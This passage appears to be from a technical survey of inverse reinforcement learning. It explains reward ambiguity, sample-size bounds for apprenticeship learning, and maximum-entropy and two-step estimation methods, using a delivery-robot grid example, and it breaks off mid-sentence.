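# Small and large datasets in inverse reinforcement learning: adapting quickly versus estimating the reward accurately

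## What inverse reinforcement learning estimates, and why the amount of data matters

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. Ng and Russell (2000) first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They proposed using it to let machines learn skills from experts and to find out what natural systems, such as animals, optimise.

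The behaviour often comes from people, and recording people takes time. Ten recordings of one person may be ready within an hour, but they leave much about the reward uncertain. Ten thousand recordings reduce that uncertainty, but they may take months to collect, and what the person wants may change in that time.

### A delivery robot on a grid

For example, a delivery robot might work on a floor divided into a four-by-four grid. The sixteen squares are the states. In each state the robot has five actions: move up, down, left or right, or stay put. The dynamics are the probabilities of reaching each possible next state, given the current state and action. On this floor every move succeeds. A policy specifies the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

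The robot starts in the bottom-left corner. A customer is in the bottom-right corner and a charging point is in the top-left corner, each three moves away. The true reward function gives 1 for every time step the robot spends on the customer's square and 0 elsewhere. A discount factor, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less, so a trip through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is worth R(s₀) + 0.9 R(s₁) + 0.9² R(s₂) + … A robot that drives straight to the customer and stays there earns 0.9³ / (1 − 0.9) = 7.29. A detour of two moves lowers this to 5.90, so the optimal policy is to drive straight. A lower discount factor shortens the planning horizon, and at 0.5 the straight trip is worth only 0.25.

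An observer who doesn't know the reward sees the floor, knows the dynamics and the discount factor, and has a recording of the robot's trip. The recording is called a demonstration, and the robot is called the expert. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) write the general problem in the same way in *Reward Compatibility*. The observer is given a decision problem without its reward and n trajectories, each from one run of the expert's policy, and must find a reward close to the expert's.

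### Why one demonstration fits many rewards

A reward of zero everywhere fits the recording, because every policy then earns zero and all of them are optimal, including the recorded one. Doubling the true reward doesn't change which route is best. Neither does adding 3 to the reward of every square, since that adds the same 30 points to every policy's total.

The charging point causes a more serious difficulty. Suppose the robot also earned r for each time step spent there. Driving to the charging point and staying would be worth 7.29 × r, so the straight trip to the customer remains optimal for any r up to 1. Because the robot never went to the charging point, the recording is consistent with a reward there that is zero, strongly negative, or almost as high as the customer's.

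Ng and Russell's condition covers all these cases at once. Let Pₑ be the table of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and Pₐ the table when the agent takes action a everywhere. The expert's policy is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

(Pₑ − Pₐ)(I − γPₑ)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state,

where γ is the discount factor and I the identity matrix. The product (I − γPₑ)⁻¹R lists what each state is worth to an agent that follows the expert from there on. The inequality therefore requires that no single deviation from the expert's action leads to better states on average. Zero satisfies it. If R satisfies it, so does any positive multiple of R. A constant added to R raises the worth of every state equally and drops out of the difference. The solutions are the compatible rewards, which Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse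 Reinforcement Learning*, and much of the later theory call the feasible reward set. They define it for rewards between −1 and 1 and a fixed number of time steps, but the idea is the same: no action may have an advantage over the expert's.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. They call the constant reward and the changes of scale "representational" and regard them as mostly harmless, since a reward in dollars and the same reward in cents express the same incentives. The charging point is an example of "experimental" ambiguity, where two different motives produce the same behaviour in the observed environment.

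When rewards attach to moves as well as squares, potential shaping is another source of ambiguity about the reward. It assigns every square an arbitrary number Φ and adds to each move's reward γ times the new square's Φ, minus the old square's Φ. Over a whole trip, these additions cancel in sequence and leave only −Φ of the starting square, whatever the route.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that whether a constant reward can explain every behaviour depends on the model of the expert. An entropy-regularised expert chooses better actions more often, but does not always choose the best one. If its reward were constant, it would choose all actions equally often, so under this model a robot that reliably drives right cannot have a constant reward.

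### What the observer wants the reward for

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the estimate is used for. The easiest goal is to perform as well as the expert in the same environment. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that an algorithm can perform nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. Any of the charging-point rewards with r below 1 would be enough for this.

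A second target is the reward itself, which an observer needs in order to know what a person cares about. Estimating it requires a convention for comparing rewards. Amin and Singh shift and rescale each non-constant reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, so (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). They then take the largest difference between the two rescaled rewards in any state. Metelli and colleagues instead compare the whole estimated set of compatible rewards with the true set. They proved that the number of queries necessary for this target grows, in the worst case, with the square of the number of states.

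The third target is a reward that still leads to good behaviour when the surroundings change. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure it by the worst loss over a set of possible dynamics: for each, they compute the best policy for the inferred reward and subtract what it earns under the true reward from the most that any policy could earn. (Their expert is entropy-regularised, so their totals also include a bonus for randomness.)

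An inferred reward can do well on one of the three targets and badly on another. Suppose a wall now blocks the direct corridor, and the shortest way to the customer takes five moves and is worth 5.90. A robot using an inferred reward with r = 0.9 at the charging point will go there and stay, because doing so is worth 6.56 under that reward, but it earns nothing under the true reward. The table compares three inferred rewards, all of which reproduce the original trip.

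| Inferred reward | Loss in the original surroundings | Largest error after rescaling | Loss once the wall is up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 at the customer, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 at the customer, 0.9 at the charging point, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 0.9 | 5.90 |
| 1 at the customer, −5 at the charging point, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |

The last two rewards are about equally wrong, but only one does any damage behind the wall, so a reward can transfer without being correct. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, cites a 2022 proof that transfer is guaranteed, even if the reward isn't fully identified, when the expert's demonstrations come from environments with linearly independent transition matrices. Skalse and Abate (2024) likewise say in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone imitating a demonstrator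 doesn't need to know the demonstrator's true intentions, but someone studying a person's preferences does.

### What more data can and cannot remove

If the observer records the same trip a thousand times, r can still be anything up to 1. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) state in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward is not identifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. This is ambiguity, and more data of the same kind do not reduce it.

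A different kind of data can reduce this uncertainty. Suppose the observer also sees trips from every other square, and the robot always heads for the customer, even when it starts at the charging point. Leaving the charging point must then be better than staying, which lowers the upper limit on r from 1 to 0.59. There is still no lower limit. Observing the agent in different surroundings can reduce the uncertainty further. Amin and Singh describe a similar grid in which the agent switches to a second goal when the first is at least eleven steps away and the second is at most four. This shows how much the agent values one goal relative to the other. Cao and colleagues show that, for entropy-regularised experts, demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

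Sampling error is a separate problem, and repeated observation does reduce it. Suppose a human expert turns right at a certain junction 80 per cent of the time. An observer who has seen ten passages will typically misjudge that share by about 13 percentage points, and one who has seen a thousand by about 1.3. If the floor is slippery and the observer does not know how often a move fails, the observer must estimate that from counts too. Metelli and colleagues use the observed frequencies of the expert's actions and of the transitions to compute the rewards compatible with both.

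Villin and colleagues describe both ambiguity and sampling error by how sensitively the expert's optimal policy would respond to a change in the reward in each possible direction. A few demonstrations are enough to estimate the reward in directions where the response is strong, but many are needed where it is weak. If the policy would not respond at all, as with potential shaping or rewards in states the expert cannot reach, the reward in that direction cannot be estimated from any number of demonstrations.

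### What counts as one sample

Calling a dataset small or large means little without a unit. Villin and colleagues count whole trajectories, so one demonstration is one sample, while other work counts state-action pairs. A ten-step recording of the delivery robot contains ten such pairs, but seven of them show the robot standing at the customer's square. A hundred recordings therefore yield a thousand pairs that cover only four of the sixteen squares. The same happens in standard test problems. In econirl's software example *Gridworld navigation*, every trajectory starts in one corner and ends at the goal, so the data contain few or no visits to squares off that path.

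A third unit is the query to a simulator. Lazzati and colleagues distinguish a forward model, where the learner must start at the beginning and follow some policy, from a generative model, where the learner can name any state and receive a sample of the expert's action there, or name a state and an action and receive a sample of the next state. On the deterministic floor, sixteen queries about the expert and eighty about the dynamics would cover everything. These queries are easy to run in software, but a human expert would have to be placed in every square and asked for a decision. Bounds in different units do not convert directly into one another, and some results count only the data for learning the dynamics, not the demonstrations, as the main table of Lazzati and colleagues does.

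### Estimation error and approximation error

Statistical learning theory has its own way of dividing error. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, sets it out for classification, where a method chooses one rule from a fixed class of rules:

total error = error of the best rule in the class + (error of the chosen rule − error of the best rule in the class).

The first term is the approximation error and the second is the estimation error. In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward class, the set of reward functions a method may choose from, takes the place of the class of rules. Suppose the expert avoids a crowded square in the middle of the floor, and the reward class has a single adjustable number, the reward at the customer's square. A hundred thousand trips will then give a very precise value for that number, so the estimation error is almost zero,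 but the approximation error is as large as before because no value of that number can represent the avoidance. A class with one number per square can represent it, but has sixteen numbers to estimate.

Approximation error is the part of the total error that comes from using too simple a model, and a larger dataset does not reduce it. The term is easy to misread because "approximating the reward well" usually means that the total error is small. Real reward classes always have some approximation error because, as the survey on dynamic discrete choice notes, the features in a model inevitably miss factors the expert cared about.

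A wrong model of how the expert acts on the reward has a similar effect, and more recordings will not correct it. Skalse and Abate give discounting as an example. Most methods assume that the value of a reward falls by a constant factor per time step, while behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, steeply at first and then more slowly.

Ambiguity adds to the error only when the observer measures error on the reward itself or on behaviour in new surroundings. If the observer instead measures how well the inferred reward predicts the expert's actions, the charging-point rewards with r below 1 all have zero error, because they predict the recorded trip perfectly.

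### When the size of the dataset forces a choice

More relevant data from an unchanging expert do not by themselves worsen the best achievable estimate, because a learner with a thousand recordings can pick ten at random, ignore the rest, and do as well as a learner who had only ten. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reach a related conclusion for Bayesian learners. If the learner's prior and model of the data are both correct, the error averaged over all the problems the prior covers never rises as data accumulate, though it can rise on an individual problem.

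However, some standard methods can get worse on average with more training data, at any sample size. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019) proved this in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* for methods that pick the rule with the lowest error on the training data. Viering and Loog's review gives the example of a linear classifier whose error peaks when the number of examples roughly equals the number of features. Suitable regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions) removes this peak. These are faults of the methods, since Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022) showed that every learnable class of rules has some learner whose expected error does not go up with more data.

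Small and large datasets therefore conflict only under some further condition, most obviously when the reward changes. Suppose the customer moves to the top-right corner after fifty deliveries, and the observer has seen five deliveries since. A method that pools all fifty-five gives 91 per cent of the weight to the old address. An observer who knows the date of the move can discard the earlier recordings. Otherwise, the observer must decide how far back to look, and a short window contains few data while a long one may mix two addresses. Viering and Loog describe a comparable case in time-series modelling, where the noise changes at every step and ordinary least squares gets worse as data arrive. Fitting the same model by likelihood removes the problem, so the deterioration came from ignoring the change in noise rather than from the extra data.

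Recordings of other tasks or other people, which are often plentiful, raise the same issue. They help to the extent that the rewards are alike. Where the rewards differ, a method trained on all the recordings together can do worse on the target person than one trained without the others, a problem called negative transfer.

In other cases the larger dataset would give the better estimate, but the observer lacks the resources or time to collect it. Villin and colleagues point out that a robotics laboratory can easily change the mass or friction of an object, while each demonstration requires a skilled operator. A machine that has to assist a new user on the first day has only the recordings made that day.

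The last condition concerns the model. Sterkenburg gives the standard guarantee for classification: the gap between error on the training data and true error is at most a constant times √((d − log δ)/m). Here m is the number of examples, δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, and d is the VC dimension of the model class, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Halving the bound takes four times as many examples, and a more flexible class needs more examples for the same bound. A class can be very flexible with few parameters. For example, the sine curves with one adjustable frequency have an infinite VC dimension. The bound does not carry over directly to rewards, but more flexible reward classes also need more data. With twenty trips, a reward class with one or two adjustable numbers may come closer to the truth than a neural network with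 thousands, but with twenty thousand trips the network may come closer.

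## Matching an expert's performance from few demonstrations (2000 to 2007)

An observer who wants to act on an inferred reward has to pick one of the rewards compatible with the observed behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell proposed a rule for picking one. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng avoided that choice by aiming only to match the expert's performance, and they calculated how many demonstrations are enough to do so.

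### Choosing one compatible reward

Ng and Russell's condition for a compatible reward is equivalent to Pₑv ≥ Pₐv for every action a, where v is the vector of state values under the expert's policy. A state's value is its own reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, so v = R + γPₑv. Solving for v gives the matrix inverse in their formula.

Among the rewards that satisfy this, Ng and Russell prefer those that make the expert's action much better than the next best one and that are zero in most states. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write the rule as maximising

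(sum over states of the expert's advantage over the next-best action) − λ × (sum over states of |R|),

subject to the inequalities and a cap on the size of each reward. Without the cap, doubling the reward would always double the advantage. The number λ sets how strongly the rule favours zeros. Linear-programming software can find the exact optimum.

In a corridor of three squares with the customer at the right-hand end, the robot can only move left or right, a move into an end wall leaves it in place, and the expert always moves right. If the rewards are l at the left end, m in the middle and c at the customer's square, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the advantages add up to 3.8c − 1.8m − 2l. With rewards capped at 1 in size and λ = 0, the rule assigns 1 to the customer's square and −1 to the other two. For λ between 2 and 3.8 it assigns 1 to the customer's square and 0 to the others,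 and above 3.8 it assigns 0 everywhere. Zhu and colleagues derive a general formula for the threshold above which all rewards are 0, and suggest searching for a λ just below it. The expert behaves identically in all three cases, so whether it appears to dislike the empty squares depends on the choice of λ.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the rule on a 16-by-16 grid where each action has a 10 per cent chance of producing a random move. They supplied the optimal action for all 256 squares, so there was no sampling error. The inferred reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true reward (1 means the two are proportional, and a random reward scores about 0). The best policy under the inferred reward agreed with the expert's in 94 per cent of the squares.

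Ng and Russell also proposed a version of their method for an expert known only from recorded trajectories. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe it as an important first step but not very practical. Recordings may also show an expert switching between conflicting goals, and Zhu and colleagues point out that the method is then likely to return a useless reward of zero everywhere.

### Matching discounted feature averages

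Abbeel and Ng assume that a designer can list k features of each state, all numbers between 0 and 1, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w·φ(s). In a driving task, the features might indicate whether the car has hit something and which lane it is in. The designer knows the features but not the weights, whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

The total reward that a policy π can expect is then w·μ(π), where

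μ(π) = the expected value of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

These k numbers are the policy's discounted feature averages, or "feature expectations" in Abbeel and Ng's terms. They depend on the policy and the dynamics, but not on the reward. If the learner's averages lie within a distance ε of the expert's averages μ_E, then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε.

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 also have a Euclidean length of at most 1. The bound holds for every permitted w, so the learner doesn't need to know the true one.

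To find such a policy, the algorithm alternates between proposing a reward and solving for its best policy:

1. Start with any policy and compute its averages.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If the margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

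Some mixture of the policies on the final list has averages within ε of the expert's, even if no single policy does. To use the mixture, the learner picks one policy at random at the start of each trip and follows it to the end. The number of rounds is at most of order k/(ε(1 − γ))² times a logarithm. Extra rounds require more computing time but no more demonstrations.

On the delivery floor, with one feature per square, the averages are the discounted time spent on each square. The expert's straight trip gives 1 for the starting square, 0.9 and 0.81 for the two corridor squares, and 7.29 for the customer's square. Suppose the learner's first policy is to stand still, which gives 10 for the starting square and 0 elsewhere. The weights in step 2 point from the learner's averages towards the expert's, so they are −0.77 for the starting square, 0.08 and 0.07 for the corridor, and 0.63 for the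 customer. The best policy for these weights is to drive straight to the customer, so the algorithm stops. If the learner's first policy is instead to drive to the charging point, the weights are 0.70 for the customer and −0.70 for the charging point, with small values along the two routes, and the final policy is the same.

The learner finds the right route both times, but neither set of weights is the true reward. The corridor squares receive a positive weight only because the expert drove through them and the learner had not. The forum post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* therefore describes the proposed reward as a classifier that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's attempts so far.

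### How many demonstrations are enough

In practice the learner has to estimate μ_E from m recordings. For a single feature, each recording gives one discounted total, and multiplying it by 1 − γ puts it between 0 and 1. Because the recordings are independent and the scaled totals are bounded, Hoeffding's inequality applies, and the chance that their average differs from its expected value by more than τ is at most 2 exp(−2τ²m). By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the k features has such an error is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2k exp(−2τ²m).

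Abbeel and Ng set τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k), which allows each unscaled average an error of ε/(2√k). Together, k errors of that size have a length of at most ε/2. The algorithm then matches the estimated averages to within another ε/2, for a total of ε. Setting 2k exp(−2τ²m) ≤ δ and solving for m gives their theorem: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner earns no less than the expert's total minus ε, whatever the true weights, if

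m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

Suppose the delivery floor is slippery, so that recordings differ from one another, and there are sixteen features. With a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can earn a total discounted reward of more than 10. If the learner may fall short of the expert by ε = 1, a tenth of that maximum, with a 5 per cent chance of failure, the theorem gives 3,200 × ln 640, or 20,677 recordings. Halving ε quadruples the number of recordings, and doubling the number of features slightly more than doubles it.

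### A game against the worst reward

In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, recast the problem as a game. One player chooses the weights that make the learner look worst beside the expert, and the learner chooses the mixture of policies that does best against those weights. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, so the designer has to know in advance whether more of each feature is good or bad. The value of the game is

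v* = max over mixtures ψ, min over weights w, of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

This value can't be negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the weights are chosen before the policy. A learner who knows the weights can then choose the best policy for them, which does at least as well as the expert.

The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round, it computes the best policy for the current weights, compares that policy's averages with the expert's, and shifts weight towards the features on which the learner lags. At the end, it picks one of these policies at random, with equal probability. The number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

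Syed and Schapire guarantee a total of at least the expert's plus v* − ε, with probability 1 − δ, if

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ),

where ε′ is at most ε/3 when there are no other errors. In the sixteen-feature case this gives 11,631 recordings. The table keeps the same ε, δ and discount factor and varies the number of features.

| Number of features | Recordings, 2004 bound | Recordings, 2007 bound |
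|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,753 | 7,888 |
| 16 | 20,677 | 11,631 |
| 64 | 100,452 | 14,126 |
| 1,000 | 2,119,327 | 19,074 |

The older bound is smaller when there are fewer than nine features, but the newer one is far smaller when there are many. The 2004 proof bounds the Euclidean length of the vector of all k errors, so each average has to be more accurate as k grows. The newer bound uses only the largest error in any single average. Because the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the error in the total reward can't exceed that largest error. Each average therefore needs only a fixed accuracy, and k appears only inside the logarithm, through the union bound.

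The improvement comes more from the analysis than from the game. Syed and Schapire believe that their count of required recordings also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. If the learner picks the policy that minimizes the largest gap between its feature averages and the recorded ones, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 1,293 recordings for sixteen features between 0 and 1. The 2007 bound is nine times larger because it allows features between −1 and 1 and divides the permitted error by three instead of two.

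Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the earlier guarantee to problems with safety constraints and to experts who act partly at random. The number of recordings still grows with the logarithm of the number of features, and their theorem also specifies the length of each recording. For sixteen features it gives 20,677 recordings of 42 steps, and for a thousand features it gives 33,910 recordings.

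The game formulation also lets the learner outperform the expert. Syed and Schapire demonstrated this in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced both figures, while the game method matched the speed but had 0.5 collisions per second. A second expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The game method drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road, and it did exactly the same with no expert. In that case, the good driving came from the designer's knowledge of which features were desirable, and the demonstrations made no visible difference.

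A designer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can include both it and its negative. This raises the count only to 12,934 in the sixteen-feature case, but it also forces v* to zero, so the learner goes back to imitating the expert.

### Tests with far fewer recordings

Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 blocks. Each block had one feature, and a few blocks carried a reward. Thirty per cent of actions failed and produced a random move. Their method approached the expert's performance with a few trajectories, and it needed even fewer when they specified which blocks carried a reward.

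They compared learning a reward with three ways of copying the expert directly. The simplest repeated the expert's action in any square that appeared in the recordings and acted at random elsewhere, so it needed far more trajectories to cover the 16,384 squares. The other two used a single rule for choosing actions throughout each block. They did better than simple copying at first but never reached the expert's performance, because one rule per block can't represent the expert's policy. Extra trajectories did not remove this approximation error. The reward model was just as small, with 64 weights, but planning with it could produce a different action in every square. The test favoured the reward model, since the true reward was constant within each block and the planner knew the dynamics exactly.

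In a second test, one of the authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that involved deliberately hitting other cars. Each recording contained 1,200 samples, and there were fifteen features. For each style, the authors chose a policy by inspection after thirty rounds and judged that it reproduced the style. The match was close for the polite style, where the driver and the learned policy both spent 60 per cent of the time in the right lane. It was looser for the aggressive style, where the driver spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy spent 32 per cent. The authors could not measure the loss because the experiment had no true reward.

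The weights from the driving test are a less reliable guide to what the driver wanted. In the polite style, the driver preferred the right lane to the middle lane, and the middle lane to the left. The weights were 0.0318 for the right lane, 0.0078 for the middle and 0.0077 for the left, so they barely reflected the preference for the middle lane over the left.

The theorems require thousands of recordings because they allow for totals that vary as widely as possible between recordings, and for the worst-case weights. On a dry delivery floor, where the robot always drives the same way, one recording gives the averages exactly. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the worst-case weights may be extremely unlikely given what the expert did. They draw many rewards that fit the recorded actions, compute how much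 a policy would lose under each, and report a high quantile of these losses with 95 per cent confidence. Their method needs several orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations than earlier high-confidence bounds. But the result depends on a prior over rewards and on a model of how often the expert makes mistakes, neither of which the feature-matching guarantee needs.

### New surroundings, unknown dynamics and missing features

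The guarantee holds only for the surroundings in which the expert gave the demonstrations. It also applies only to the average over starting states. If one trip in a hundred starts at the charging point, a robot that never finds the customer from there loses 5.31 on that trip but only 0.05 on average, well within the allowance of 1. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets the stricter goal of matching the expert's averages from every starting state.

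Inferring a reward that works under new dynamics is harder. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved, for a class of experts that includes entropy-regularised ones, that an inferred reward leads to the right behaviour under all nearby dynamics and all safety limits only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. Matching the expert's feature averages doesn't ensure this, and the known guarantees for recovering the reward require data that grow polynomially with the number of states. The choice of features can help. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the expert's exact behaviour determines the reward completely if, roughly, no weighted sum of the features has the same effect as potential shaping or a safety cost. An observer who knows the dynamics can check this condition.

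Both algorithms also need to know the dynamics to compute the best policy for each proposed reward. Syed and Schapire sketch a way to estimate the dynamics from the expert's recordings. The learner keeps the state-action pairs that the expert visited often and treats every other pair as leading to a dead end, so it avoids actions whose results it has hardly seen. The number of recordings that suffices then grows with the cube of the number of states and with 1/ε³. Doubling the number of states multiplies the main term by more than eight, so the logarithmic dependence on the number of features no longer keeps the total small.

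*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives separate lower bounds on the expert data and the environment interactions needed by learners that see the expert's features but not the actions. With known dynamics, the amount of expert data must grow at least as fast as 1/((1 − γ)²ε²), so needing four times as much data to halve ε is unavoidable in this setting, though other assumptions permit faster rates. With unknown dynamics, even a learner that knows the expert's feature averages exactly needs on the order of d/((1 − γ)²ε²) interactions with the environment, where d is the number of features, so more demonstrations cannot replace these interactions.

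If the features can't express the true reward, the guarantee weakens gradually. Suppose the sixteen features record only the robot's position, while the true reward also varies by up to 0.05 per step in either direction depending on who is nearby. Over a whole trip, this can change a policy's total by 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. Comparing two policies doubles the possible error to 1, which uses up the entire error allowance, so Syed and Schapire's theorem can't give a number of recordings that would be enough. With an error of 0.025 per step, half the allowance remains, and the sufficient number rises from 11,631 to 46,523. Adding features for who is nearby would increase the number much less if they expressed the reward exactly. Even with 64 features in total, 14,126 recordings would be enough.

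## Modelling noisy experts, and how fast the error falls (2008 to 2026)

Ng and Russell's condition assumes an expert who never makes a mistake. If a driver takes the slower of two roads one morning, no reward that favours the faster road satisfies the condition. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm tolerates such mistakes, but it leaves many rewards and policies to choose from. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) gave every possible sequence of decisions a probability that rises with the reward the sequence earns. They developed the method for noisy, imperfect data from real driving and navigation, and used it to model route preferences and to infer a driver's destination from part of a trip.

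### The softmax policy

An entropy-regularised expert maximises its expected reward plus β times the entropy of its action choices. Entropy measures how random the choices are, and β is the temperature. The best policy for this objective is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β), with V(s) = β log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/β).

Here Q(s, a) is the reward for action a plus the expected V of the next state, and V(s) is a smoothed version of the value of the best action. The expert almost always takes the best action when β is near zero and picks almost at random when β is very large.

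In a 2010 thesis, Ziebart derived this softmax policy by choosing the most random policy among all those that match the expert's feature averages. Economists had already reached the same formula in the 1980s. In Rust's model of when to replace bus engines, the decision-maker always takes the best action, but the value of each action includes a random shock that the observer can't see. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues showed in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) that both approaches maximise the same expected likelihood.

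The likelihood of a demonstration is the probability of its starting state, times π(a|s) for each recorded action, times the probability of each recorded transition. Only the action probabilities depend on the reward, so the observer looks for the reward that maximises the sum of log π(a|s) over all recorded steps. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the derivative of the expected log-likelihood with respect to each weight is proportional to the expert's average total of that feature minus the model's. This difference is zero at the maximum, so the fitted policy matches the expert's average feature totals.

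### What noisy choices reveal

Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = β log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)).

An expert who turns right 80 per cent of the time and left 20 per cent therefore values the right turn 1.39β more than the left. If the split is 99 to 1, the difference is 4.60β. A perfect expert would turn right every time in both cases, and the observer would learn only which turn is better.

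This helps with the charging point on the delivery floor. Suppose each recording has ten steps, there is no discounting, and β is 1. When every move succeeds, multiplying the action probabilities along a trip gives

probability of the trip = exp((total reward of the trip − V(s₀))/β).

A robot that drives straight to the customer stands there for seven steps and earns 7. One that drives straight to the charging point earns 7r. A noisy expert is twice as likely to make the trip to the customer as the trip to the charging point if r is 0.9, 33 times as likely if r is 0.5, and 1,097 times as likely if r is 0. Recordings of a perfect expert were consistent with any r up to 1, but with a noisy expert the observer can estimate r by counting how often it makes each trip.

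Some ambiguity remains because potential shaping doesn't change a softmax policy either, and doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves every choice probability the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that choices alone therefore determine the reward only relative to the noise scale.

### Estimating the policy before the reward

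Maximising the likelihood is slow because every change to the reward requires solving for V and Q again. In 1993 the economists Hotz and Miller proposed a shortcut that first estimates the expert's policy from the frequencies of the observed actions. It then computes Q as if the agent will follow this estimated policy after the current step. For a fixed policy, Q depends linearly on the reward, so each change to the reward requires only matrix multiplications. In 2002 Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed repeating the calculation, each time replacing the previous policy estimate with the newly fitted policy.

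Sanghvi and colleagues compared both two-step versions with full optimisation on three simulated problems. The table shows some of their training times in seconds.

| Problem | Full optimisation | Repeated two-step | Single two-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 10,000 states | 4,196 | 589 | 194 |
| Coloured objects, 16-by-16 grid | 32 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Coloured objects, 64-by-64 grid | 10,699 | 341 | 104 |

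In every setting tested, the two-step methods were 7 to 103 times faster, with the largest gains on the largest grid. How much accuracy they lose depends on the features and the amount of data.

In a grid with obstacles, the reward had only three features, marking the path, the obstacles and the goal. The number of trajectories ranged from 1 to 50. Full optimisation did well with very few, while both two-step methods did poorly and caught up only as the number grew. Full optimisation uses only the average feature totals of the trajectories, and a few trajectories are enough to show that the expert avoids obstacles everywhere. The two-step methods need the expert's action probabilities in individual squares, including squares that a few trajectories never reach.

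The mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, had a separate feature for each of its 10,000 states, so full optimisation, like the two-step methods, had to learn about each state separately. All three methods were poor with 100 trajectories and performed equally well from about 400 onwards. The object grids used a neural network as the reward and 1 to 200 trajectories. The methods did equally badly there with few trajectories and equally well with many. With plentiful data, the two-step methods were therefore faster and almost as accurate as full optimisation. With few data, full optimisation was worth the computing time only when a small set of features described the reward. The evidence is thin, with three random seeds for each of the first two problems.

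Where the data are missing also matters. Sanghvi and colleagues removed the policy estimates from parts of the obstacle grid. The repeated two-step method still recovered the reward without estimates for the central corridor, because the neighbouring squares led back towards the goal, but it failed without estimates for the half of the grid below the corridor. Full optimisation did well in both cases.

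### Classification and regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* turns the two steps into standard machine-learning tasks. A classifier first estimates log π(a|s), the log-probability of each action in each state. With β set to 1, log π is itself a compatible reward. Under this reward, V(s) = log Σₐ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0 in every state, so an agent that considers only the next reward behaves like the expert.

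This reward is enough for comparing policies under the same dynamics and discount factor, but it says little about what the expert wants. All other compatible rewards differ from it by potential shaping, so the observer needs a convention to select one. For example, the observer may know that staying put earns nothing in any state. The method then finds a function Q that satisfies

Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) + γ × expected Q(next state, stay),

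and reports r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, stay). It finds Q by repeated regression. Each round predicts the right-hand side from the state and action, with the previous round's Q on the right. The method uses the recorded transitions directly, so it doesn't need a separate model of the dynamics. More general conventions fix a weighted average of the rewards in each state, which also works for continuous actions.

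Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the error of the recovered reward is at most

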